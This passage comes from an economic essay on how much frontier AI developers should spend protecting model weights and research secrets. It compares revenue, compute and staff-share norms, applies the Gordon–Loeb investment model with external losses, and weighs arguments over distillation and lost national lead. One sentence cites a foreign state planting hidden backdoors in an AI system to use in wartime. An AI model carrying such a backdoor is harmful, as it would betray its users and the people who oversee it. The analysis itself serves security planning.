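Suppose A doubles its compute to $24 billion without hiring anyone. Its target under the 10.9% rule rises by $1.31 billion. The compute it loses to encryption and isolation also doubles, to $720 million, but that cost is excluded from any comparison with ordinary companies. Among its direct costs, physical protection and vetting might at worst double, adding $20 million, so most of the extra $1.31 billion would have no obvious use.

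A fixed percentage is also a poor standard for small developers. Suppose the defences whose cost does not depend on the number of chips come to $150 million a year. That is 1.25% of A's compute spending and 5% of B's. A rule set at 1.25% would give B only a quarter of what it needs, while a rule set at 5% would require A to spend $600 million.

Ordinary companies do not have this problem. Avasant found that an organisation's size has little influence on the percentage it spends on IT security, probably because staff, laptops, accounts and IT budgets grow together. An AI developer, however, can add a billion dollars of chips and keep the same 400 employees. A fixed sum plus a small percentage of compute spending would suit it better. But somebody would have to calculate the fixed sum from the cost of the defences themselves, and the survey average would then add very little.

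### Compute as an early sign of what is at stake

Before a model earns anything, compute spending is still a better guide than revenue to how much a thief could take. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai had revenue of $27 million and spent $183 million on research and training compute. A board that looked only at sales would have seen a very small company and missed that it was building something expensive. The cost of training is also a rough first measure of what the weights are worth to their owner.

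Developers have to reserve chips and data-centre space before a large training run, so a board that approves $3 billion of compute for next year can approve the security for it at the same meeting. The security may be needed before training ends, because a model stolen partway through could already be dangerous. Anthropic committed in version 2.2 of its policy to monitor a model's abilities during training. If they matched those of a model that needed ASL-3 security, it would pause training until that security was in place.

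The compute bill is an unreliable measure of a model's ability because better training methods produce an equally capable model for less money. For this reason, Anthropic tracked "effective compute", which combines the amount of calculation with improvements in method. The company treated a fourfold rise in effective compute on risk-related tests, meaning an improvement equal to training with four times the compute, as a reason for a full assessment. If A halved its training bill through better methods, the target would fall, but a thief would gain just as much from a copy of the model, and might gain more by also taking the improved methods.

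The target also changes with the price of compute. If a cloud company gave A a 20% discount on its compute, A's bill would fall by $2.4 billion and its security target by $262 million, even though A would be using the same chips. A failed training run costs as much as a successful one, so it raises the target by the same amount, but it leaves little worth stealing.

An auditor can check compute spending fairly well, since cloud companies and chip suppliers have their own records of what they sold. Private developers will want to disclose the total in confidence, because rivals could use it to estimate how large the next model will be. It is easier for a developer to manipulate the total by shifting spending to other companies. It can move contracts into an affiliate, or have a partner train the model in return for a share of the model.

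Moving costs out of the security budget lowers this ratio, as it does the share of revenue, and ordinary companies already spread costs this way. According to Hinton, 38% of the organisations in the 2026 survey paid for AI tools from their IT, data or innovation budgets instead of the security budget.

### Share of staff

Measuring security staff as a share of all employees avoids the argument over chips, because the share does not change when a developer rents another data centre. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require "roughly 5-10% of employees" to do security and security-adjacent work. The range is unusual because it comes from an AI developer and refers to a particular standard of protection, but the company gave no calculation for it.

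Anthropic required the standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It was meant to stop a limited set of attackers: hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, most insiders, and state programmes that attack many targets at once with known methods.

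Anthropic's standard left out states that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to systems that handle the weights. Anthropic said it excluded the strongest outside attackers because further tests should confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. That may be reasonable for a model whose main risk is that it helps beginners. But the standard does not cover the state most likely to steal a strategic AI asset, so 5% to 10% is at best a lower bound for protecting one.

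The range is also a year and a half old. In the table of planned measures in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic committed to maintaining or improving on its ASL-3 protections but didn't name a share of staff. It also recommended security close to RAND's fourth level for the industry's more dangerous models. The 5% to 10% range is therefore best read as what one developer expected to need in May 2025 against weaker attackers.

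For Developer A, with 5,000 employees, the range is 250 to 500 people. At $600,000 each, they would cost $150 million to $300 million a year. Developer B would need 20 to 40 people, costing $12 million to $24 million. These amounts cover only staff. If pay made up 39% of the security budget, as in the 2025 IANS survey, the full budgets would be about $385 million to $769 million for A and $31 million to $62 million for B. These totals are rough because an AI developer may well divide its money differently.

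B's target is far more sensible than the $0.75 million it gets from the revenue norm, but A's target is still 12.5 times B's. B would have 20 people for the job that A gives to 250. Staffing two monitoring desks day and night would take ten of them, leaving ten for everything else, from background checks to storage system design.

Whether A meets the lower end of the range depends on what counts as "security-adjacent". Its 150 dedicated staff are 3% of the workforce, which is below the range. Another 2,000 engineers each give 5% of their time to security, which equals 100 full-time jobs and brings A to exactly 5%. A manager could inflate the figure to 43% by counting all 2,000 engineers as security-adjacent. An auditor should accept only full-time equivalents and list the part-time work separately, since Anthropic's wording refers to employees dedicated to the work.

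Staff share may also become harder to interpret as software does more of the work. In the 2026 IANS survey, 91% of security chiefs expected AI to make their teams more productive over the next year, Lagonsin reported, and 53% expected it to reduce the need for additional staff, according to Hinton. Software rose from 29% to 35% of the average security budget between the two surveys, while pay fell from 39% to 37%, though a new budget category for AI tools accounts for part of the change. The rest of the company may shrink too. If A automated half of its non-security jobs and kept the same 150 security staff, their share would rise from 3% to nearly 6%, which is within Anthropic's range.

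## Estimate what a theft would cost the developer

Spending $300 million a year on security is reasonable if a theft would cost the developer $10 billion, and foolish if it would cost $100 million. Judging spending by the value of the protected asset therefore starts with estimating the damage. The developer estimates its private loss, which is the damage it would bear itself, and multiplies it by the probability of a theft in a given year to get its expected loss. Economists have a formula for how much to spend on reducing that loss. The estimate excludes harm to everyone else, which may be much larger.

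### The cost of training the model again

The cost of making the model is the easiest value to look up, but it depends on how much of the research one counts. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that final training runs, which produce the weights of the models a company releases, took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. OpenAI spent about $500 million of its $5 billion on these runs, and the rest on experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models it never released. MiniMax's share would be about 12% without one video model.

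Under the split used earlier, Developer A spends 60% of its compute budget on research and Developer B spends 95%, which comes to $7.2 billion and $2.85 billion a year. If final training runs take the same share of research compute at A as at OpenAI, and the same share at B as at Z.ai, they cost about $0.7 billion for A and $0.35 billion for B.

However, a developer whose weights are stolen still has its own copy, so it doesn't have to pay any of this. Replacement cost would be the right measure of the loss only if the intruder also destroyed the original and every backup, which a spy has little reason to do.

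Replacement cost is closer to what the thief saves. Denain and Wu point out that most of the money spent on a model goes on finding out what works, so a competitor who learns this could reproduce the model for a fraction of the original cost. A thief who took A's training methods instead of its weights would still have to pay $0.7 billion for the final runs, but could avoid much of the other $6.5 billion. A developer that values its secrets at the price of the final run will therefore protect its methods too little.

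The figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year.

### The income lost to a rival

A theft reduces the owner's income if a rival uses the copy to win customers. The loss depends on how many customers leave, how much profit they brought in and how long they stay away. Suppose a rival uses A's weights to take a quarter of A's customers for six months. A loses $2.5 billion of revenue but no longer needs the compute that served those customers. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimated that OpenAI kept about 30% of its revenue in late 2025 after paying for the compute that served its customers. At the same margin, A loses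 $750 million of profit.

The loss could approach the full $2.5 billion if A's contracts require it to pay for the idle chips anyway. A might also cut prices to keep its customers, since a rival that paid nothing for training can charge less. A 10% price cut for six months would cost A $1 billion. Developer B has so few customers that losing a quarter of them for six months would cost it only $4 million in profit.

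Lost income is a reasonable measure of a theft's cost when the thief is a competitor. But a foreign intelligence service can run the model in secret without taking any customers, so the theft that a government fears most might not reduce the developer's sales.

### The fall in market value

Investors value a company for the profits they expect it to make. If news of a theft lowers the company's market value, the fall is a rough estimate of the future profit investors think it has lost, plus fines, legal costs and damage to its reputation. This method can give a realistic figure for B, whose value lies almost entirely in what it might earn later.

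Suppose investors value A at $200 billion and B at $20 billion, and a theft would cut A's value by 5% and B's by 15%. The private losses would then be $10 billion for A and $3 billion for B. B loses a larger share because it has little to sell except its models, while A also has a brand, established customers and products built around its models.

| Value of the weights, $ billion | Developer A | Developer B |
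|---|---|---|
| Repeating a year's final training runs | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Repeating a year's research compute | 7.2 | 2.85 |
| Profit lost if a quarter of customers leave for six months | 0.75 | 0.004 |
| Fall in market value | 10 | 3 |

The fall in market value is in principle the best of these measures, because it covers the whole private loss. It already includes lost income, so adding the two together would count that income twice. But the fall is hard to estimate. A 3% move on an ordinary day changes the value of a $200 billion company by $6 billion, which could hide most of the effect of a theft. Many developers have no share price, and investors can't react to a theft that nobody has discovered. A board also has to estimate the fall in advance, and managers who want a small security budget can easily argue for 1% instead of 5%.

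### How quickly the value fades

Sevilla and colleagues compare leading AI models to infrastructure that loses value rapidly. Their main example is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and replaced four months later. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. During GPT-5's four months, OpenAI earned about $6 billion in revenue from all its products, and about $2 billion in profit after paying for the compute to serve customers. It had spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch.

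On these figures, even if a theft on release day had driven away every customer until the next model arrived, OpenAI would have lost $2 billion in profit, well below the $5 billion cost of development. If the profit came in evenly, a theft after three months would have put only $0.5 billion at risk.

Free models catch up too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best downloadable model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Customers who want those capabilities therefore have a free alternative after about half a year, even if no one steals the original.

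A board should still base the loss on everything an intruder could take in one theft, including models in training, rather than only on what A's current model has left to earn. An intruder who reaches the released model may also find its successor, whose earnings are all still to come. Training methods probably keep their value longer than weights do, because a developer can reuse them in the next model.

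### From expected loss to a budget

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. The Gordon–Loeb model uses four quantities:

- *v*, the vulnerability, is the probability of a theft without any additional security spending.
- *L* is the loss if the theft happens.
- *z* is the additional security spending.
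- *S*(*z*, *v*), the breach function, is the probability of a theft that remains after the company has spent *z*.

Gordon and Loeb's *L* accounts for the chance that nobody attacks. The examples here assume at least one attack every year, so *L* equals the private loss.

With no additional spending, the probability of a theft is *v*, so *S*(0, *v*) = *v*. Gordon and Loeb assume that every further dollar lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before. The company then wants to minimise the sum of its remaining expected loss and its spending:

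total cost = *S*(*z*, *v*) × *L* + *z*

As *z* rises, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is lowest where one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Writing *S*′ for the change in probability per extra dollar, this condition is:

−*S*′(*z*, *v*) × *L* = 1

To get a figure for *z*, one needs a formula for *S*. Gordon and Loeb studied two classes of breach function. The first is:

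*S* = *v* ÷ (α*z* + 1)^β

Here α and β describe how much protection the money buys, with α above zero and β at least 1. In the simplest case, β = 1, the condition becomes α*vL* ÷ (α*z* + 1)² = 1. Taking the square root and rearranging gives the best level of spending:

*z*\* = (√(α*vL*) − 1) ÷ α

If α*vL* is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar, and the best level is zero.

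In the second class, each equal amount of spending multiplies the remaining probability by the same factor:

*S* = *v*^(α*z* + 1)

The same steps give:

*z*\* = ln(α*vL* × ln(1/*v*)) ÷ (α × ln(1/*v*))

where ln is the natural logarithm.

### Where the 37% ceiling comes from

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that for both classes the best level of spending is never more than 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37% (*e* is the constant 2.718...). It is easiest to see for the second class. If *x* stands for α*vL* × ln(1/*v*), dividing *z*\* by the expected loss *vL* leaves:

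*z*\* ÷ *vL* = ln(*x*) ÷ *x*

This ratio is zero when *x* is 1, rises to a peak of 1/*e* when *x* equals *e*, and then falls. No combination of loss, vulnerability and α can raise it above 1/*e*.

For the first class, the highest possible ratio is (β ÷ (β + 1))^(β + 1). This is 25% when β is 1, about 30% when β is 2 and about 35% when β is 10. It approaches 1/*e* as β grows but never reaches it.

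A company should spend the most on security, relative to its expected loss, when protection is neither very expensive nor very cheap. If protection is very expensive, hardly any of it is worth buying, and if it is very cheap, a small budget removes most of the risk.

The 37% is a ceiling, so a company that always spent 37% of its expected loss would nearly always spend more than the formula gives, and sometimes several times more. The percentage applies to the expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. With a 30% chance of losing $10 billion, the expected loss is $3 billion and the ceiling is 37% of that, or about $1.1 billion.

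An auditor can also work backward from the ceiling. A's security costs $570 million a year, including lost compute. Within these two classes, A's own losses justify that spending only if A would expect to lose at least $1.55 billion a year without it.

### What the formula gives the two developers

Suppose both developers would face a 30% chance of theft each year if they had only the protection that comes free with ordinary software and buildings. With β = 1 and α = 0.02 per $ million, the first $50 million of spending halves that chance. A's expected loss is $3 billion and B's is $900 million.

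For A, α*vL* is 0.02 × 0.3 × 10,000 = 60. The square root is about 7.75, so A should spend (7.75 − 1) ÷ 0.02, or about $337 million a year. For B, α*vL* is 18, and the same calculation gives about $162 million a year. That is more than B's revenue but only about 5% of its compute spending.

| Developer A's spending, $ million | Chance of theft a year | Remaining expected loss, $ million | Total cost, $ million |
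|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 50 | 15% | 1,500 | 1,550 |
| 150 | 7.5% | 750 | 900 |
| 337 | 3.9% | 388 | 725 |
| 570 | 2.4% | 242 | 812 |
| 1,000 | 1.4% | 143 | 1,143 |

The formula weighs every cost of protection against the loss, so A's lost compute counts, and its $570 million is $233 million above the target. The extra security prevents some losses, so the total cost is only $87 million above the minimum. Part of the money also protects customer records and the payroll, whose loss is not in the $10 billion. Gordon and Loeb's formula does not cover spending that protects several things at once.

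A's private loss is 3.3 times B's, but its target is only 2.1 times B's because the formula takes a square root. The square root also makes the target less sensitive to errors in the estimated loss. If A's private loss were $40 billion instead of $10 billion, its target would rise from $337 million to $725 million, so a fourfold error in the loss changes the target by a factor of about two.

Mistakes about α matter more, because they can change whether the developer should spend anything at all.

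| α per $ million | Spending that halves the chance of theft | Developer A's target, $ million | Developer B's target, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $50 million | 337 | 162 |
| 0.002 | $500 million | 725 | 171 |
| 0.0002 | $5 billion | 0 | 0 |

If protection becomes ten times as expensive, A's target more than doubles, and its $570 million is too little instead of too much. A second tenfold increase lowers the target to zero, because the first $1 million would then reduce the chance of theft by only 0.006 percentage points, which is worth $0.6 million to A, and each later dollar would reduce it by even less.

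The right α depends on the thief. It could easily be 0.02 against a criminal gang and 0.0002 against a foreign intelligence service with years to prepare. A developer that considered only its private loss might then sensibly defend itself against the gang but not against the intelligence service.

The second class of breach function can give equally abrupt results. With α = 0.002, A's target is about $820 million if the chance of theft starts at 30%, and about $3 billion if it starts at 90%. But if it starts at 96%, the target is zero, because in this class, nearly certain thefts are extremely expensive to prevent. Gordon and Loeb concluded that companies may do best to concentrate on information of medium vulnerability. That advice suits a company with many kinds of information to protect, but an AI developer that followed it would leave its most exposed weights undefended.

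### Finding the numbers

Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple way to find the probability of a breach, and RAND counted only one or two irreversible leaks, too few to estimate it from. In a more recent case, reported by 林 (2026) in *警惕AI資安風險*, intruders at the American start-up Fireworks AI gained access in October 2026 to incomplete model weights belonging to some of its customers. The company's first statement had mentioned no sign of access to customers' models. The breach is evidence that *v* is above zero, but one case at a start-up can't show whether it is 5% or 50% for Developer A.

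A developer can learn something about α by testing its defences. If a hired team's attempts to break in succeed half as often after a $50 million security programme, α is about 0.02 against attackers like that team. The developer learns much less from such a test about an intelligence service, which may recruit an employee or tamper with equipment before the developer receives it.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to using the Gordon–Loeb model, describes a method that doesn't need an exact formula. The company values each set of information separately and estimates how likely a breach of each one is. It then raises its planned spending on each set by $1 million at a time, as long as the next $1 million would reduce the expected loss by more than $1 million. In the guide's invented example, a maker of household appliances has information worth $20 million to $100 million per set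 and spends at most $4 million on any one set. An AI developer could do the same for its weights, training methods and customer records. An auditor could then check the reasons for each step, which is easier than checking a single figure for α.

### Defences that work only once complete

Gordon and Loeb proved the 37% ceiling for their two classes of breach functions and left open whether it held more widely. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, Lelarge and Baryshnikov later extended it to a large range of breach functions, while Willemson and Hausken showed that it can fail for functions that do not meet Lelarge's assumptions.

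The ceiling holds, for example, whenever each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining probability than the dollar before. Suppose the best level of spending is *z*, and that at this point another dollar would cut the remaining probability *S* by a fraction *k*. The last dollar must save exactly one dollar, so *kSL* = 1. Every earlier dollar cut the probability by at least the fraction *k*, so *S* is at most *v* × *e*^(−*kz*). Combining the two and multiplying by *z* gives:

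*z* ≤ *vL* × *kz* × *e*^(−*kz*)

The product *kz* × *e*^(−*kz*) is never more than 1/*e*, so spending can't exceed *vL* ÷ *e*. Both of Gordon and Loeb's classes meet the condition.

Some cases do not meet this condition. Suppose each $100 million A spends on security lowers its 30% chance of theft by 1.5 percentage points, until the chance reaches zero at $2 billion. Every $100 million saves A $150 million in expected losses, so A should spend the full $2 billion, which is 67% of its initial expected loss. The condition fails because the share of the remaining probability that each $100 million removes rises from a twentieth at first to all of it at the end.

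Many real defences reduce risk even less gradually. Keeping the weights encrypted on 99 servers does little good if a hundredth server holds an unprotected copy. Suppose a complete defence costs $2 billion a year and reduces the chance of theft from 30% to 1%, while a partial defence achieves nothing. A should buy the complete defence, because it reduces expected losses by $2.9 billion, which is more than it costs. But a board that judged each $1 million of spending separately would never complete it, because no step before the last would appear to pay for itself.

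The same defence would save B only $870 million, so B should not buy it on private grounds and would remain the easier target.

*Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) adapts the Gordon–Loeb model to security spending whose benefits come in steps. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry plans to rate companies' security from three to five stars, and a company that spends almost enough for four stars still has only three. The model also includes the extra business a rating brings, since customers may refuse to buy from companies without one. In the simulations, generous subsidies for the lowest rating could weaken the incentive to reach the next one, and companies settled for the minimum.

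An AI developer could face similar incentives if governments bought only from developers with certified security. Extra sales would help pay for the defences, so B might choose more protection than its private loss alone would justify. But it would have little reason to exceed the level its customers required.

### Attackers who respond

In the Gordon–Loeb model, spending changes the chance that an attack succeeds but not the chance that someone attacks. Gordon and Loeb say they did not consider how attackers adapt their strategies. In a model by Matsuura, which Kanai and Matsuura later built on, spending can reduce both chances. Attackers may give up when a company's defences slow them down, and may not start if a public rating warns them in advance. Deterrence makes security more valuable to the company that buys it, although a thief deterred by one company may turn to another.

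Thieves may also try harder as the weights become more valuable. Suppose A's next model doubles its private loss to $20 billion. If nothing else changes, A's target rises from $337 million to about $498 million. If more attackers also raise the initial chance of theft from 30% to 60%, the target is about $725 million. If those attackers are also more skilled, so that each dollar buys half as much protection, the target is about $995 million, almost three times the original. A developer that updates only the value of its weights will therefore budget too little for a more capable model.

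Attacks may also come in bursts. The intruders at Fireworks AI used stolen credentials in early October, and on 24 October they entered a development machine after a breach at one of the company's cloud suppliers. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the original model, which treats the threat as constant, to attacks that cluster in time. If attacks on AI developers follow this pattern, A would benefit from keeping part of its $337 million in reserve to bring in more staff and outside help quickly after a first intrusion.

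Kanai and Matsuura list several other extensions. Krutilla and colleagues model defences that lose value over time, so a developer has to keep spending to stay equally safe. Farrow and Szanton include spending that reduces the size of the loss as well as its probability. Their extension is useful for a company that can restore damaged files from a backup, but less useful for an AI developer, which can't retrieve a stolen copy. Other researchers combine security spending with insurance, which could compensate A's shareholders, but the thief would still have the weights.

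The original formula also assumes that the company is neutral towards risk, meaning it regards a 10% chance of losing $3 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $300 million. A could perhaps take that view. For B, a $3 billion loss might frighten off the investors who pay for its chips, so B could reasonably spend more than $162 million to avoid it. Gordon and Loeb agree that the more averse a company is to risk, the more it should spend. For the same reason, they warn that their model is not intended for catastrophic losses or for protecting national assets.

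## Add the losses that fall outside the developer

Developer A's target of $337 million a year is based only on the $10 billion that A would lose in a theft. If a hostile government used the stolen model to break into power stations, the stations' owners and customers would bear damage that A's estimate leaves out. Economists call a cost that one party imposes on others an externality. For a strategic AI asset, the external loss could be many times the private loss, which is the main reason to suspect that spending norms drawn from ordinary firms are too low for AI developers.

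### Why companies leave the external loss out

Managers compare the cost of security with what their own company stands to lose. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, gives the example of a foreign state that plants backdoors in an AI system and saves them for a war. The backdoors don't affect the company's profits in peacetime, so it has little financial reason to look for them. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, points out that if the public never learns of a hack, users and national security may suffer while the company loses neither money nor reputation.

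Revenue norms have the same omission, because they average the budgets of companies that mostly considered their own losses. The error is modest for a retailer. If customers and banks together lose as much to card fraud as the shop does, the total loss is twice the private loss. With an external loss of $100 billion, the total would be 11 times A's private loss and 34 times B's.

Competition makes companies even less willing to spend. Nevo argues that a developer that invests heavily in security falls behind rivals that do not. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls this a tragedy of the commons in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Measures that slow one company's research by 10% may hurt it commercially, although the country would be better off if every company accepted them. Nevo says that in 2025 Google DeepMind planned only the second of RAND's five levels of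 defence for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. That level does not stop criminal syndicates or disloyal insiders.

Lawsuits could in principle make the developer pay for the external loss, but a company cannot lose more than it owns. Developer B is worth $20 billion. If a theft did $100 billion of harm and the courts held B responsible for all of it, B would go bankrupt and the victims would still bear most of the harm. If the model could do $1 trillion of harm, B's owners would still have only $20 billion at stake, so the extra danger gives them no further reason to spend on security.

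### The Gordon–Loeb model with external losses

Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, added external losses to the Gordon–Loeb model. They left the breach function *S*(*z*, *v*) alone and split the loss into a private part, *L*ₚ, and an external part, *L*ₑ. A company that looks after itself minimises *S* × *L*ₚ + *z*. The socially best level of spending minimises the cost to everyone:

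total social cost = *S*(*z*, *v*) × (*L*ₚ + *L*ₑ) + *z*

This is lowest where one more dollar of security saves the company and everyone else one dollar between them:

−*S*′(*z*, *v*) × (*L*ₚ + *L*ₑ) = 1

A company stops spending earlier, when the last dollar saves it one dollar. If the external loss is $100 billion, the last dollar of A's $337 million also saves other people $10, and the last dollar of B's $162 million also saves them about $33.

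The 37% ceiling now applies to the whole expected loss. For A, a 30% chance of a $110 billion loss gives an expected loss of $33 billion and a ceiling of about $12.1 billion. Gordon and colleagues also concluded that external losses raise the best level of spending by no more than 37% of the expected external loss. That second limit holds easily for losses as large as A's, but it can fail when the external loss is small. If protection would save the developer slightly less than it costs, then under the first class of breach function, counting the external loss can raise the best level of spending by nearly half of the expected external loss.

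They concluded that companies will almost certainly spend too little unless they account for external losses, and that governments are justified in considering regulation or incentives. Their extension is still risk-neutral, so a government that especially wants to avoid a catastrophe would spend more than the formula gives.

### What $100 billion does to the two targets

For Developer A, with α = 0.02, α*vL* is now 0.02 × 0.3 × 110,000 = 660. The square root is about 25.7, so the target is (25.7 − 1) ÷ 0.02, or about $1.23 billion a year. For Developer B, α*vL* is 618 and the target is about $1.19 billion.

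| α per $ million | A, private loss only | A, with external loss | B, private loss only | B, with external loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $337 million | $1.23 billion | $162 million | $1.19 billion |
| 0.002 | $725 million | $3.56 billion | $171 million | $3.43 billion |
| 0.0002 | 0 | $7.8 billion | 0 | $7.4 billion |

The gap between the two developers almost disappears, because a theft from either would do the same harm to others. A's $570 million of security spending is $233 million too much if we count only A's own losses, but $664 million too little once we include the losses to others.

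With α = 0.02, A's total loss grows elevenfold but its target grows less than fourfold, because each further dollar buys less protection than the one before. In this breach function, the benefit of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the square of α*z* + 1. When the loss is 11 times as large, it is worth spending until one more dollar is one-eleventh as effective, which happens when α*z* + 1 has grown by the square root of 11, or about 3.3 times. The chance of theft falls by the same factor, from 3.9% to 1.2% a year. In the second class of breach function, with α = 0.002, the target rises even more slowly, from about $820 million to $1.8 billion.

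With α = 0.0002, A's target rises from zero to $7.8 billion. The first $1 million of protection is worth $0.6 million to A alone, but $6.6 million to A and everyone else together. This case, where protection is expensive, is probably the more relevant one, because a foreign intelligence service is the hardest thief to stop and the most likely to cause a loss of this kind.

Even spending $7.8 billion a year on security would leave a 12% chance of theft. The remaining expected loss would be about $12.8 billion, for a total of $20.7 billion with the cost of security included, slightly more than A's revenue. The formula assumes the weights will exist, so it leaves out the choice of whether to create them. If protection really is that expensive, it may be better to delay the model until protection gets cheaper. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) takes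 this position, arguing that it makes no sense for America to let its companies push the frontier before they can keep out state hackers.

### How to put a price on national security

The $100 billion is an assumption. A board or regulator could try to replace it with an estimate of the lead a theft would destroy, the cost of regaining that lead, or the harm the thief could do with the model.

Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, put China's AI industry seven to eight months behind the American frontier in May 2026, and warn that stolen weights and research could shorten a rival's development time. No market sets a price for a month of lead, but the cost of export controls allows a rough estimate. Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that the controls on Nvidia's chips cost American investors hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps tripled the cost of compute for Chinese developers.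 He also estimated that better methods make compute about three times as productive each year. On those figures, the controls were worth about a year of progress in methods. If they cost $100 billion to $300 billion, a month of lead cost $8 billion to $25 billion, and seven and a half months cost roughly $63 billion to $188 billion.

That calculation could easily be wrong. Aschenbrenner made the comparison in passing, and a government that imposes a cost on investors might not pay the same sum from its own budget. The loss of the lead might also be temporary, because a thief who steals one model and learns nothing from it falls behind again when the developer finishes the next one.

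Regaining the lead would cost A more than the $4.5 billion it spends on seven and a half months of research compute, at $7.2 billion a year. A was going to do that research anyway, so it has to work faster than planned to pull ahead. Suppose doubling its research compute makes A a quarter faster. It would then need 30 months to gain seven and a half, at an extra cost of $18 billion.

Estimates of loss vary most for misuse. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists ransoms of $4.4 million paid by Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million by the casino company Caesars in 2023 and $19 million by the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges in 2026. Victims also pay for disruption, legal fees and recovery. If a stolen model led to 1,000 additional attacks that cost $20 million each, the harm would be $20 billion.

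*Closing the AI Security Gap* raises the possibility that stolen models could contribute to new pandemics, and describes a sudden jump in biological capabilities within six to twelve months as plausible. Suppose a pandemic would cost $10 trillion. If a theft has a 0.1% chance of causing one that would not otherwise have happened, the expected harm is $10 billion. If the chance is 5%, the expected harm is $500 billion. A board cannot use past cases to determine which percentage is closer.

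| Estimate of the external loss | External loss, $ billion | A's target if α = 0.02, $ billion | A's target if α = 0.0002, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven and a half months of A's research compute | 4.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion pandemic | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Doubling A's research compute until it regains the lead | 18 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 additional cyberattacks | 20 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
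| Lost lead, low price per month | 63 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| Lost lead, high price per month | 188 | 1.7 | 12.2 |
| 5% chance of a $10 trillion pandemic | 500 | 2.7 | 22.7 |

The highest estimate is more than 100 times the lowest. A single theft could cause several of these losses. A regulator should add harm from misuse to the value of the lost lead, but not the cost of regaining that lead, because that would count the same damage twice.

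If protection is cheap, the uncertainty is tolerable. A hundredfold difference in the external loss changes A's target by a factor of about 6.5, and every estimate in the table gives a target above the private target of $337 million. If protection is expensive, A's target could be zero or more than its entire revenue, depending on the estimate. A regulator can still use a threshold. With α = 0.0002, the first dollar of security is worth spending once the external loss exceeds about $6.7 billion, so the regulator only needs to judge whether a theft would do more harm than that to decide whether to require A to start spending.

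### The case that stolen weights matter less

The thief may soon be able to get the same abilities for free from public models. Epoch AI found that the best downloadable model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, which is close to Rosen and Covino's estimate for China. A theft therefore makes some of the harm happen sooner instead of causing it. Suppose the $100 billion in harm is spread evenly over two years of unrestricted use. If an equally capable model becomes free to download after six months, only $25 billion of the harm is due to the theft. A's target falls from $1.23 billion to about $675 million with α = 0.02, and from $7.8 billion to about $2.2 billion with α = 0.0002.

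Guarding the weights also doesn't stop distillation, which Brundage concedes is hard to prevent without making the product less useful. He considers the objection that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reproduced OpenAI's o1 model for a few million dollars. If imitation is that cheap, spending billions to protect the original weights achieves little.

Others think a developer's research secrets matter more than its model weights. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that stealing GPT-4's weights without the methods for building it would not help China much, while research secrets could be worth a ten- to hundredfold increase in compute. He also wrote that thousands of people at the leading companies had access to the most important secrets, and that some talked about them at parties. If he is right, a developer could encrypt every copy of its weights and still lose most of what a rival state wants.

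Security may also damage the lead it is meant to protect. Brundage considers a measure untenable if it slows a company by half or drives its researchers to a competitor. He adds that American companies depend on many foreign citizens, so requiring everyone to have a security clearance could destroy the companies' lead.

### Replies

The comparison with public models leaves out the models that developers keep internal. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes these as considerably more capable than anything the public can use, and as the first to gain dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. A thief who steals them gains more than six or seven months.

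A few months can also matter a great deal to defenders. Rosen and Covino explain that restricting a model like Anthropic's Mythos to selected users gives defenders an advantage if they share their findings quickly enough for software to be repaired. If the model is stolen on the first day, they lose much of that advantage. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed working attack fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. At that speed, an attacker could do a lot of damage in half a year.

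Brundage responds to the imitation argument by saying that people overstate what distillation achieves. DeepSeek's R1 model, even if it was partly distilled from o1, performed worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests. He also thinks reproducing o1 really cost far more than the figure people quote. A rival can only distil a model it can query, so the imitation argument is much stronger for A's public models than for its internal ones.

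Brundage and Aschenbrenner disagree about whether a developer can protect its research secrets. Brundage expects it to be too costly to protect a large share of them, because an employee can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. He would concentrate on weights, which are large and which few people need to handle directly. Aschenbrenner thinks the secrets can be protected, because perhaps only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough, and trading firms keep secrets that a competitor could learn in an hour's conversation. He also wanted work on protecting weights to start immediately, because it would take years and future weights would matter far more than GPT-4's.

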